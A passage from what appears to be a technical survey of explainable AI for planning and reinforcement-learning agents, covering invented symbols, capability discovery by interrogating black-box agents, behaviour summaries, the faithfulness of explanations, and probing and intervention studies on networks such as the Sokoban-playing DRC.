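DRS would probably keep a skull concept if the database had one, because a skull greatly changes the value of moving left, but it can't add a missing concept. It also discards the evidence that one is missing, because it saves time by merging all states that look the same under the complete database. If two merged states had very different Q-values, that would show that the database lacks a concept, and the size of the difference would show how much the missing concept matters. The experiments didn't involve human users, so we don't know whether people find the selected concepts helpful. In the grid world, DRS kept on average three of the four concepts for the agent's direction and none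 of the five for the key's horizontal position. This choice makes sense for an agent but might puzzle a person who asks about the key.

### Symbols invented by machines

A program could also invent its own symbols. In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez derive symbols from skills that a robot already has. Each symbol stands for a set of states, such as those in which a skill can start or those it leads to. A person might understand a symbol that means "where climbing down the ladder ends". But if the symbol means "the states where moving left works", using it to explain Joe's death would be circular, because the explanation would be that moving left failed in a state where it doesn't work.

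Latplan, a system by Asai and Fukunaga (2018), starts from images. A neural network compresses each image into a string of bits, and an ordinary planner searches for a sequence of bit strings that leads to the goal. The network can turn these strings back into images, so a person can follow the plan as a series of pictures, but the bits themselves have no names. In both systems, the symbols only have to be usable by a planner, so they may mean nothing to a person.

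For this reason, Sreedharan and Kambhampati consider systems like Latplan ill-suited to explanation, but they suggest checking whether an invented symbol, or a combination of several, matches a concept the user already has. This check would need many labels. If a program compared 5,000 combinations unrelated to the concept with ten labelled screens, five of them positive, about five combinations would match all ten labels by chance, assuming each was true half the time.

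Language models avoid the problem of nameless bits because they start from words. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, the robot planning system mentioned earlier, a vision-language model proposes predicates in ordinary language, and a learning algorithm keeps a small set useful for planning. People can read these predicates, but the experiments tested whether the robot could solve new tasks, not whether people would apply the predicates to the same images as the system does.

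*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a concept with a readable name may not mean what the user expects. GRAIL trains agents that follow logical rules such as "go right if left of a ladder". Researchers previously had to define "left of" for each game. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder only helps if the player is on the same platform. In *Skiing*, the player has to steer before reaching a flag, so "left of the flag" should also include positions further up the slope.

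GRAIL prompts a language model to write a general definition as a short piece of code that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 to 1. A small neural network then learns its own version while the agent plays. Training rewards the network for a high score and penalises it for differing from the language model's definition across a grid of 49 × 49 positions. The penalty can shrink over time so that the game has more influence later.

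| Source of the definitions | *Kangaroo* score | *Seaquest* score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from the game alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet | 3,625 | 981 |

These scores come from simplified games without enemies. In *Kangaroo*, the agent needed both the language model and the experience of playing. In *Seaquest*, it did almost as well without the language model. The *Kangaroo* agents also improved as their definitions moved further from the language model's. This could make the words misleading in an explanation, because training rewards whatever meaning helps the agent win, even if a player would never use the word that way.

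Some of the learned meanings did not match the ordinary meanings of the words. Shindo and colleagues found that "left of ladder" could be true for a ladder on a different platform, and that "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top earned a large reward. They attribute these errors mostly to a weak penalty for disagreement. The name "left of ladder" looks clear, so it may mislead without anyone noticing, whereas a user who sees "p17" knows that it needs explaining.

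The researchers judged the meanings themselves by inspecting heatmaps of where each concept was true. For *Kangaroo*, they showed maps from the best of three training runs and reported similar patterns in the others. GRAIL also doesn't invent new concepts, because it starts with a fixed list of predicates and a separate program that locates the objects. It could correct a bad definition of "next to skull" but wouldn't detect that the concept was missing from the list.

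None of these projects tested whether people understood the symbols, but a simple quiz used by Sreedharan and colleagues could do this. Before participants in one of their studies played Sokoban, they learned five concepts and then matched them to new states. The same quiz would work for an invented bit or a learned version of "left of". A symbol shouldn't be used in an explanation if people who have studied the examples can't tell which new screens it applies to.

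## Describing everything a black-box agent can do

Every explanation so far starts from a user's question about one plan. Someone who has just bought a household robot may have no plan in mind and only want to know what the robot can do, and when. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, note that most non-experts hesitate to question a new AI tool and often don't know which questions would reveal its limits. Their program is therefore designed to describe everything the agent can do, in the user's words, before anyone asks.

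### Keystrokes and capabilities

The main example is a game like *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, get a key and escape through a door. The agent controls Link with keystrokes, and a list of what each keystroke does would be accurate but not very helpful. For example, pressing E makes Link pick up the key if he is beside it, but defeats Ganon if Link is beside Ganon and facing him.

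A capability is a change in the world that the agent can reliably bring about with its own planner or policy. In this game, "defeat the monster" means that if Link is next to a living monster, the agent can reach a state where the monster is gone. A capability has preconditions and effects, like an action in STRIPS, but the agent may need several keystrokes to carry it out, and a different sequence each time.

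Agents that play the same game with the same keystrokes can have different capabilities. Suppose one agent has learned to fight and another has only learned to run away. Pressing E does the same thing for both, but only the fighter can defeat Ganon. Retraining the other agent may give it this capability without changing its keystrokes, which would make the old description of the agent out of date.

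### Interrogating an agent about its actions

*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, dealt with an easier problem. The user already understood the names of the agent's actions, such as "load truck", so the agent interrogation algorithm only had to find each action's preconditions and effects. The algorithm gives the agent a starting state and a short plan to run in a simulator, then records how many steps succeeded and what was true at the end. For example, a delivery agent given a plan to load the same package onto the same truck twice will complete one step and stop with the package in the truck.

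Even a small task has a huge number of possible models. Before an action, a fact may have to be true, have to be false or not matter, and the action can then make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations for each action and fact. Two are redundant because the action sets the fact to the value it already had to have, which leaves seven. With two actions and five facts, there are 7¹⁰ possible models, or about 282 million.

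The algorithm determines one detail at a time, such as whether "the package is at this location" is a precondition of "load truck", instead of testing every candidate model. It builds three models that differ only in this detail and then searches for a plan for which two of them predict different outcomes.

An ordinary planner can find such a plan. The algorithm gives it a planning problem with two copies of every fact, one for each model, and each action updates both copies. The goal is to make the copies differ or to reach a state where only one model allows the next action. The agent then runs the plan, and the algorithm discards any model whose prediction was wrong. Because all the other details are still undecided, discarding one of the three models eliminates a third of the remaining complete models.

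Sometimes the agent can't finish the plan because the plan violates a precondition that the algorithm hasn't learned yet. The algorithm then finds a state where the failed action works, and tests one at a time the facts that differ between that state and the one where the action failed.

Verma and colleagues tested this on ten tasks from the International Planning Competition, with the true model hidden from the algorithm. It learned the correct model each time, using between 17 and 535 queries. Five of the tasks show how the work grows:

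| Task | Facts per action | Actions | Details to settle | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

The number of details is twice the number of facts times the number of actions, because each fact can matter both before and after an action. Most queries took milliseconds, but those for Freecell took 2.24 seconds on average and about 20 minutes in total.

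The researchers also compared their algorithm with FAMA, which learns action models from recorded behaviour. They gave FAMA random three-step recordings. FAMA sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more data, so a user wouldn't have known when to stop. The researchers' algorithm had an advantage because it could choose its own experiments, but the comparison also shows why that ability is useful.

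In two further tests, the agent reported its states as images, and hand-written classifiers translated them into facts. The algorithm again found the correct models, using 201 queries for a version of Sokoban and 252 for a game called Doors. Doors has only ten facts and two actions, so the algorithm used more than six queries for each of the game's 40 details. It can therefore need more queries per detail than the table suggests. The algorithm can't handle classifier errors, which Verma and colleagues leave to future work.

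In all these tests, the responses depend only on the rules for each action, not on the agent's policy. To describe what a particular agent can achieve, the program has to let the agent choose its own actions.

### Finding capabilities in the agent's behaviour

The capability discovery algorithm does this by first watching the agent and then testing what it saw. The first part works like this:

1. Give the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal, and record the states it passes through.
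2. Translate each state into the user's predicates, which are concepts that can apply to different objects, such as "next to". If neighbouring states have the same description, treat them as one. The Zelda vocabulary doesn't include the direction Link is facing, for example, so turning on the spot doesn't count as a change.
3. Treat each remaining change as a candidate capability. The facts that appeared or disappeared are its effects. A fact that was false beforehand can't be a requirement, and a fact that was true can't be forbidden.
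4. Replace the objects with parameters. "Link in cell 6 defeats Ganon in cell 5" becomes "a player in one cell defeats a monster in another".
5. Merge candidates whose preconditions and effects now match.

The resulting descriptions are incomplete. For example, if Link had already picked up the key when he defeated Ganon, the key might be a precondition or irrelevant to the fight. A description can also omit an effect that was true before the agent acted.

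The second part therefore uses the interrogation algorithm to settle each predicate, with capabilities in place of actions. But the agent may not know what "defeat the monster" means, so the program can't give it a plan made of capabilities. Instead, the program works out which states the plan should pass through and turns them into concrete game states, or waypoints. The agent then tries to get from each waypoint to the next in its own way.

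In the paper's example, the program tests how "the monster is alive" belongs in the preconditions of "defeat the monster". It compares a version that requires the condition to be true with one that requires it to be false. The first waypoint has Link next to a living Ganon, and the second is the same scene without Ganon. The agent reaches the second waypoint, so the program discards the version that requires the monster to be dead already.

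A similar query can settle the question about the key. Link starts next to a living Ganon without the key, and the target is the same scene with Ganon gone:

| Version of "defeat the monster" | Can the agent reach the target? |
|---|---|
| Link must have the key | no |
| Link must not have the key | yes |
| the key is irrelevant | yes |

Link had the key when he won in the recording, so the program has ruled out the version that requires him not to have it. If the agent now succeeds without the key, the program can also rule out the version that requires it, so the key must be irrelevant.

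A failure is harder to interpret. The game may not let any agent defeat Ganon without the key, or this agent's policy may always fetch the key first. Either would limit what this agent can do, but only a rule of the game would also limit other agents.

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on four grid-based games: the Zelda game, *Cook-Me-Pasta* (combining ingredients), *Escape* (pushing blocks into holes), and *Snowman* (assembling a snowman in the right order). Some agents used A* search, a standard method for finding a path to a goal, and others followed hand-coded policies. None had learned its policy through reinforcement learning.

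The number of queries grew with the size of the grid. It was nearly always higher for the hand-coded policies, because many waypoints didn't fit the routes those policies took. But each query to a policy took less time, since a policy only has to follow its rules while A* has to search. The paper shows these results as graphs. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the finished descriptions, and relies instead on proofs and a user study that tested whether people could work with them.

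### What the proofs leave open

The proofs assume that actions always have the same results, that the program can see the whole state, and that the user's vocabulary can express the agent's capabilities. They also assume that the agent can move between any two states with the same description. This would fail in a game where Link has a limited number of arrows and the vocabulary doesn't mention them, because he can go from three arrows to none but not back. The program might then list "shoot the monster" as a capability after seeing it work with three arrows, and the user would expect it to work with none.

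A more basic problem is that the paper counts a capability as one the agent really has if some sequence of keystrokes leads to the promised state. A* will find such a sequence if there is one, but a fixed policy may never choose it. For agents with fixed policies, the proof therefore guarantees only that the promised state is reachable in the game, not that the agent will reach it, even though the waypoint queries do test the agent itself.

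It is also unclear how far the agent may travel between two waypoints. Suppose Link starts three cells away from Ganon, and the target is the same scene without Ganon. A search agent can walk over, defeat Ganon and walk back. This should show that Link doesn't have to start next to Ganon, yet the published description of the capability lists "next to" as a precondition. A limit on keystrokes would explain that precondition, but the published algorithm doesn't include one.

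Finally, the program can only find capabilities that appear in the recordings. Verma and colleagues prove that it will eventually find all of them if it gets unlimited random recordings in which every capability has some chance of appearing. With a limited number, it will probably miss the rare ones. If the agent uses a capability in 1% of tasks, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100 independent tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). The agent may therefore be able to do things that aren't on the list, which matters most for safety when those things are dangerous.

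### When the same command can have different results

A real robot may drop a cup that it picked up without trouble a minute earlier. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, extended the interrogation method to agents like this. Their algorithm, Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE), learns the probability of each outcome as well as the preconditions. The paper gives this example for a café robot's "pick item" command:

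| Preconditions | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| the arm is empty, the battery has charge, and the robot and the item are at the same location | the robot holds the item (70%), the battery runs out (20%), nothing changes (10%) |

The agent has to supply the names of its capabilities and accept them as commands, because QACE doesn't discover capabilities itself. This requirement is reasonable for a robot that people control with commands, but not for an agent that only presses keys.

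A fixed plan is no longer a good query, because the second step may be impossible if the first goes wrong. QACE instead gives the agent a small policy, such as "if the arm is empty, pick up an item; if the robot is holding something, go to the dishwasher". Whichever outcomes occur along the way, the policy leads to a state where two competing models make different predictions. The agent runs the policy several times (five in the experiments), and QACE uses the recordings to discard models. After identifying which outcomes are possible, QACE estimates their probabilities by counting how often each occurred.

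Observing rare outcomes can take many runs. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 59% chance of not appearing in five independent runs (0.9⁵), although QACE can combine recordings from different queries. The proof that the probabilities are correct requires that the number of runs grows without limit and that the program can distinguish the outcomes in at least one state.

Verma and colleagues prove that the preconditions and effects QACE finds are real even if the user's vocabulary is incomplete, but in that case QACE may miss others. For example, a user who never mentioned the battery could get a correct list of the other preconditions for the robot's actions and still not know why it sometimes stops.

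QACE's accuracy is easier to judge than that of capability discovery, because the researchers compared the learned models with the true ones. They measured variational distance, here the average difference between the true and learned probabilities of a transition. If a robot picks up a cup 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the difference for that transition is 0.1. The average was close to zero for all five agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, a first responder and a lift controller. For each agent, QACE trained on one problem with at most seven objects and was tested on problems with more objects.

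The researchers compared QACE with GLIB, which explores by setting unusual goals, on every agent except the café robot. QACE finished sooner for three of the four. It also needed at most 4% as many samples to match the best accuracy that one version of GLIB reached. GLIB was slightly better for the warehouse robot. The researchers attribute this to the robot having only two capabilities, but their table lists four for the warehouse robot and two for the driver.

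Only the café robot had to turn commands into continuous movements. The other four agents came from standard planning problems, whose true models already consist of preconditions and effects. The near-zero error therefore shows that QACE can recover a model that fits the user's vocabulary, but not how well it would describe a neural network whose behaviour doesn't fit that vocabulary as well.

### Describing what the agent tends to do

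A capability model describes what an agent can achieve, but a user may also want to know what it usually does. For example, an agent that can defeat Ganon may still avoid him whenever possible.

Hayes and Shah (2017) built an early system that answers questions about when or why an agent takes a certain action. According to *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), it finds a logical expression that covers most of the relevant states and turns it into text. For the Zelda game, the answer might be "I press E when I am next to Ganon or next to the key." Like the behaviour rules mentioned earlier, this answer wouldn't tell the user what happens after the agent presses E. The system needs much more access than the interrogation methods do. It learns a model of the task and the policy from demonstrations that programmers annotate, which requires access to the agent's code. Hayes and Shah demonstrated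 their system on example cases, whereas Amitai and colleagues tested theirs in two user studies.

ASQ-IT shows video clips instead of writing rules. The user fills in a form to specify how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the program searches a library of recordings for matches. With a simulated car, for example, the user can ask for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4. The form for this task allows 5 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 40 = 30,000 queries. In *Frogger*, a user who notices the frog hopping backwards can ask for every clip in which it does this even though the road ahead is clear.

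The program doesn't need access to the agent's code, and the clips show what the agent actually did. But the user has to work out the general pattern, and a missing clip only shows that the behaviour isn't in the library.

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, use a language model to find the pattern in an agent's behaviour. Their system, SySLLM, captions what the agent observed and did at each step of recorded episodes. GPT-4 Turbo then summarises the captions. If they don't fit into one prompt, it summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries. It writes several versions, and the system picks one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

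In one test, an agent that could see only a 3 × 3 area had to find a key and unlock a door. According to the summary, it moved forward until it met an obstacle and followed the wall on its right. This description is useful because a capability model might show only that both this agent and one with a wider view can unlock the door.

SySLLM needs only recordings and a program to write the captions, but it can't run experiments to check its claims. To check them, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch two minutes of video for each agent and write their own summaries. They split all the summaries into individual claims and compared them, giving half a point for a partial match. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the experts' claims, and 84% of SySLLM's claims matched the experts' judgements. Every expert rejected SySLLM's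 claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls".

These figures measure agreement with experts who watched a short video and could have made the same mistakes as the language model. The prompt also describes the task's objectives, so some correct claims may come from the prompt instead of the recordings. For example, one summary describes the agent opening the red door before the blue one, as the task requires. Another study, with 192 participants, compared the summaries with video highlights. About three quarters preferred the summaries, but the summaries didn't make them significantly better at recognising the right agent.

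### Testing a description by trying something else

A stricter test is to change what the agent does and see whether the description predicts the result. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to an agent built from readable parts. Its Explicit Symbolic Behavioral Model (ESBM) has predicates, weighted rules for choosing actions, short routines and "mechanisms" that predict what an action will change. If "jump when a hazard is close" has a weight of 3 and "climb when near a ladder" has a weight of 2, the agent jumps when both rules apply.

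This is the agent itself, so it can't be used to describe a neural network that is already trained. During training, a language model proposes small edits to the agent. The system normally accepts an edit only if it improves the game score, the answers to questions about the game or the predictions, without making any of them much worse.

To test the mechanisms, the program loads a saved game state and chooses a sequence of actions, which may differ from what the agent did at that point. It runs the sequence in the game, predicts the result with the mechanisms and compares the two. Only facts that change count towards the score, so a model that always predicts "nothing will happen" scores zero. For altered sequences, the average scores were:

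| Game | ESBM | Decision tree | Constant dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| *King Kong* | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The ESBM was much better than the alternatives, but it still missed many of the changes, especially in *King Kong*, where timing and moving hazards matter more. It also outscored an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in all three games, so an agent can evidently play well even when its explicit account of the game is often wrong. The ESBM's answers to questions looked better than its predictions. It scored between 0.73 and 0.95, depending on the game, on new questions that required supporting evidence from the model.

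The same kind of test could provide the missing accuracy figure for capability discovery. The program could load new states that satisfy the preconditions of "defeat the monster", let the agent try, and count how often it succeeds. If the agent succeeded in 100 out of 100 independent tests, the user could be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 3% of such states. The test states would have to come from situations like those the user will meet, and the tests still wouldn't reveal capabilities that the list leaves out.

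## Whether the explanation describes the agent or only the task

Counting how often an agent defeats the monster tests a claim about that agent. The preconditions and cost bounds that answer a user's foil are not tested this way, and the agent's own behaviour enters only through the plan the user asks about. The answer can therefore be correct about the game but have little to do with why the agent acted. Such an answer lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision.

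### The soundness assumption

Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent has a model of the task and that its decision process is sound for that model. In planning, a sound process returns only plans that work in its model. If the agent's model contains the rule that Joe can't move left into a skull, the agent will never return a plan in which he does, so the rule describes the agent as well as the game.

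When a planner searches with a simulator, the explanation can directly describe part of that search. The planner tries "move left" next to the skull, the simulator returns the failure state, and the planner drops that branch. The precondition summarises when this happens. But planners usually skip branches that look unpromising, so the planner may never have tried the user's foil. The explanation would then still be right about why the foil fails, although that failure played no part in the search.

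Soundness is too weak an assumption for explanations based on cost. A sound planner can return a plan that costs 20 when another costs 15. Attacking the skull still costs at least 500, but the user can't conclude from this that the agent looks for low-cost plans.

A model-free policy has no model for which an explanation could be sound, so for each agent it is an open question whether the simulator's rules have anything to do with its choices.

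Sreedharan and colleagues call fidelity (how accurately an explanation reflects the decision-making process) a critical challenge for every post hoc method. But their explanatory confidence measures only how likely the explanation is to match the task, so even a confidence of 0.999 would not show whether the explanation reflects how the agent makes decisions.

Their experiments also couldn't show whether the explanations described the agent or only the task. The researchers made the Sokoban plans and foils by playing the game themselves, so the explanations had no agent's decisions to match. They did train a reinforcement-learning agent on one version of Sokoban, but they used it to produce saliency maps for comparison.

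### Two agents, one explanation

Suppose the rooms in Joe's training game are either red or blue, and every skull is in a red room. One agent learns to jump when there is a skull on the left. Another learns to jump at that spot whenever the room is red, and its network ignores the skull. Both get full marks in training, but they behave differently when the colours change:

| Room | Agent that reacts to skulls | Agent that reacts to colour |
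|---|---|---|
| red, skull | jumps | jumps |
| blue, skull | jumps | walks into the skull |
| red, no skull | walks | jumps |
| blue, no skull | walks | walks |

A user watches each agent jump over a skull in a red room and asks why it didn't walk. The explanation depends on these inputs:

explanation = f(plan, foil, T, C, ℂ)

The explanation is computed from the plan, the foil, the simulator's transitions T and costs C, and the user's concepts ℂ, all of which are the same for both agents. It does not use the policy. Both users therefore learn, with equal confidence, that moving left requires that there be no skull on the left. This is true, but it is irrelevant for the second agent.

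Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest a check that would catch this. The program changes a concept from the explanation and tests whether the agent picks a different action. If it deletes the skull from the red room, the first agent walks but the second still jumps, so the skull wasn't the second agent's reason for jumping.

The check can mislead when an agent has two sufficient reasons for an action. Suppose an agent jumps if it sees a skull or a red room. When both are present, it will keep jumping if the program removes only one, although it uses both. The program would have to remove them together. It also needs to avoid introducing other changes when it removes something. Blanking out the skull might leave a patch of screen unlike anything the network saw in training, and the agent might change its action because of the patch rather than the skull's absence.

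Some methods build their explanations from the agent's choices. Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a causal model of a model-free agent from variables that experts choose, and is evaluated partly on how well that model predicts the agent's behaviour. A user would at least find out if the explanation predicted jumps that the agent didn't make. But how much this test can show depends on which states are tested. In rooms where skulls and red walls always occur together, a copy that attributes the second agent's behaviour to the skull predicts that behaviour perfectly.

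### Preference accounts and process accounts

In work from 2019 that Sreedharan and Kambhampati discuss, Pat Langley distinguishes two kinds of explanation an agent can give. A preference account explains why one decision is better than another, as in "Walking left would kill Joe." A process account describes how the system arrived at its decision, as in "The network's score for jumping rises when the room is red."

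Sreedharan and colleagues accept that an unsound agent may not behave as the explanation suggests, and that the user could then place undeserved trust in it. They argue that soundness doesn't matter if the system only offers a preference account, which explains why one plan is better than another according to the system's model, however the agent found the plan. They see this as useful when a person and an agent work together on better solutions.

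The reply works when the user is judging a plan. A supervisor who approves each delivery route before the truck leaves needs to know whether the route is valid and cheaper than the alternative. The supervisor doesn't need to know whether the planner found the route by careful search or by luck. The supervisor can also use the explanation to propose a better route.

It doesn't help a user who has to decide whether to let the agent act alone somewhere new. Suppose this user thinks it equally likely that Joe's agent reacts to skulls or to colour. Both agents would come with the same explanation, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay where they were:

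0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The explanation provides no evidence about which agent the user has, no matter how much confidence the program assigns to the precondition. Watching the agent once in a blue room with a skull would show which one it is. The explanation is still useful because its rule identifies skulls as the thing to vary in that test.

Users may mistake a preference account for a process account. A user who asks "why did you jump?" and is told about the skull will naturally assume that the agent noticed it. Sreedharan and Kambhampati warn that presenting such an explanation as the agent's reasoning could mislead people about what the agent can reason about. A system could reduce this risk by wording its answer as a claim about the game rather than the agent, such as "walking left fails here because there is a skull".

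### Why a trained value function doesn't reveal what the agent expected

A process account could include what the agent expected to happen. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that it is impossible in general to recover these expected events from a Q-value, which sums up the reward an agent expects from an action.

Their counterexample has a starting state with two actions. One leads to an upper state and the other to a lower state. From either state, the agent can earn 2 points or 1. Both first actions have a value of 2, so there are two optimal routes. Someone who sees only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take.

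Yau and colleagues conclude that no post hoc method can recover expected outcomes, which is more than this example supports. Their theorem covers tasks with several optimal policies. Even in the example, where a Q-value is ambiguous by itself, a program that has all the Q-values and the transition function can follow each action to its best continuation.

Simulating the future may not explain an agent's Q-values, because the simulation shows what would happen now, while the Q-values came from what happened in training. An agent may value an action at 2 because the action always earned 2 points in training, or because it earned 4 points half the time and nothing otherwise. If the training data were unrepresentative, the simulated outcomes may not match either history.

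Their remedy is to record the expectations while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, the program keeps a belief map H(s, a), which lists how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, the program updates the belief map in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

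Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action with the highest Q-value in s′, α the learning rate and γ the discount factor. The term 1₍s,a₎ counts one visit to the current state and action.

Suppose Joe loses 1 point for jumping and then gains 10 for taking the key, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and everything starting at zero. The program first updates "take key", which gives it a Q-value of 5 and a belief map with 0.5 visits to "take key". The program then updates "jump", whose Q-value becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 5) = 1.75. The belief map for "jump" contains 0.5 visits to "jump" and 0.225 to "take key". Multiplying these visits by their rewards and adding the results gives the same Q-value, 0.5 × (−1) + 0.225 × 10 = 1.75.

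Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds after every update if both tables start at zero and taking a given action in a given state always gives the same reward. The belief map therefore breaks down the Q-value the agent actually uses, including any errors in it. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, which explains why it stopped too early. A cost bound sampled from the real game would have reflected the true risk and missed the agent's error.

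The method can't explain an agent already trained without it. It also needs a lot of memory. Yau and colleagues' taxi task has 500 states and six actions, which makes 3,000 pairs of states and actions, so storing a complete belief map for every pair takes 9 million entries in total. For agents with neural networks, they trained a second network to predict the belief map. The proof no longer applies, because the networks start from random values. The second network may also generalise differently from the one that chooses the actions, so its predictions are least reliable in the new situations that a user worries about.

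They suggest recording expected concepts instead of expected states, which would need far less memory and give the user answers such as "this move will lead to a pinned knight".

"Expected outcomes" is a more accurate term for these than Yau and colleagues' "intended outcomes". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an outcome as intended if the agent would find another action just as good if that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If Joe always lands next to a rope after his jump, the belief map includes the rope. But guaranteeing that he ends up near a rope wouldn't make walking into the skull any more attractive, so he didn't jump in order to reach the rope.

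Even a perfect belief map wouldn't distinguish the two agents in the red room, because both expect to reach the key after jumping. They differ in which part of the screen leads them to expect it, and researchers have to look inside the network to find that out.

### Finding a concept and showing that the network uses it

Researchers use probes to look for concepts in a network. Like the activation classifiers described earlier, probes are simple models, usually linear, trained on the activations of an already trained network.

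*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied this method to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Regressions on its activations could accurately predict many human chess concepts. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time in training when the program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. The study also analyzed AlphaZero's play and searched for readable patterns in its activations. The results show that the network contains the information, and the timing suggests that the information matters, but the study did not change a concept inside the network to see whether the move changed.

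A small example shows why that step is necessary. Suppose a layer has one neuron that is 1 when there is a skull and another that is 1 when the room is red. The next layer computes the score for jumping:

score = 0 × skull + 3 × red

A probe on the first neuron detects skulls perfectly, but switching that neuron off changes nothing, so the information is present but unused. To show that the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as it would if the network used that concept.

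Researchers can still mislabel the feature that an intervention changes. If all the probe's training screens have skulls in red rooms and no skulls in blue ones, the probe can detect "skull" equally well from the second neuron. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction then raises the score for jumping, and the researchers may conclude that the agent uses skulls when they have found the neuron for red. The probe needs training examples in which one feature appears without the other, such as skulls in blue rooms.

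A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. The network often represents a piece more naturally as "mine" or "theirs" than as black or white. A linear probe for "black" that covers both players' turns could fail even though the network tracks every piece on the board.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati wrote in 2021 that when no human concept fits, an agent might have to teach people new ones, and that they knew of no work on the problem. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) has since tried this with AlphaZero. Its method finds directions in the network's activations without human labels and keeps those that help teach another AI agent and don't already appear in human games. Four top grandmasters then studied the concepts through chess puzzles, so nobody had to put them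 into words. If a concept helps teach another agent, it carries useful information about good moves, but this is weaker evidence that AlphaZero relies on the concept when it chooses a move.

The same questions apply to an agent's learned dynamics model. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*. Linear probes could read object positions and scores from the models' hidden states, and shifting a hidden state along a probe's direction also shifted the model's predictions. This supports the idea that a program sampling such a model will find rules the model depends on, but it doesn't show that the policy choosing the actions depends on them too.

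### Plans inside Sokoban networks

The most complete evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of network called DRC, which has no explicit model of the game. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

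The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A probe needs only 32 weights for each value, or 160 in total, so it has little capacity to work out a plan on its own. Similar probes trained on the picture of the board did far worse. The predictions across all squares often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps first, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

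For the intervention, Bush and colleagues used the probes' own weights. To make the network treat a square as "never", they added the weight vector w for "never" to that square's activations g:

g′ = g + w

They designed levels with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, and compared the results with random vectors of similar size:

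| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Disturbing the network with random vectors often sent the agent down the long route too, so the other results need to be compared with that baseline. Against it, the results for the third layer are very strong and those for boxes in the first layer are modest.

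Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on their own DRC network. They used difficult levels instead of specially designed ones and tried to change individual steps. Their intervention makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

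If the probe's weights are p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the output is 3. To raise it to 10, the formula adds 7/25 of p, which gives h′ = (1.84, 1.12). The researchers then counted how often the agent's action changed as intended. The F1 score in the second column measures how well each probe predicts the future, and a perfect score is 100:

| Probe | F1 score | Actions changed as intended | Best case |
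|---|---|---|---|
| direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

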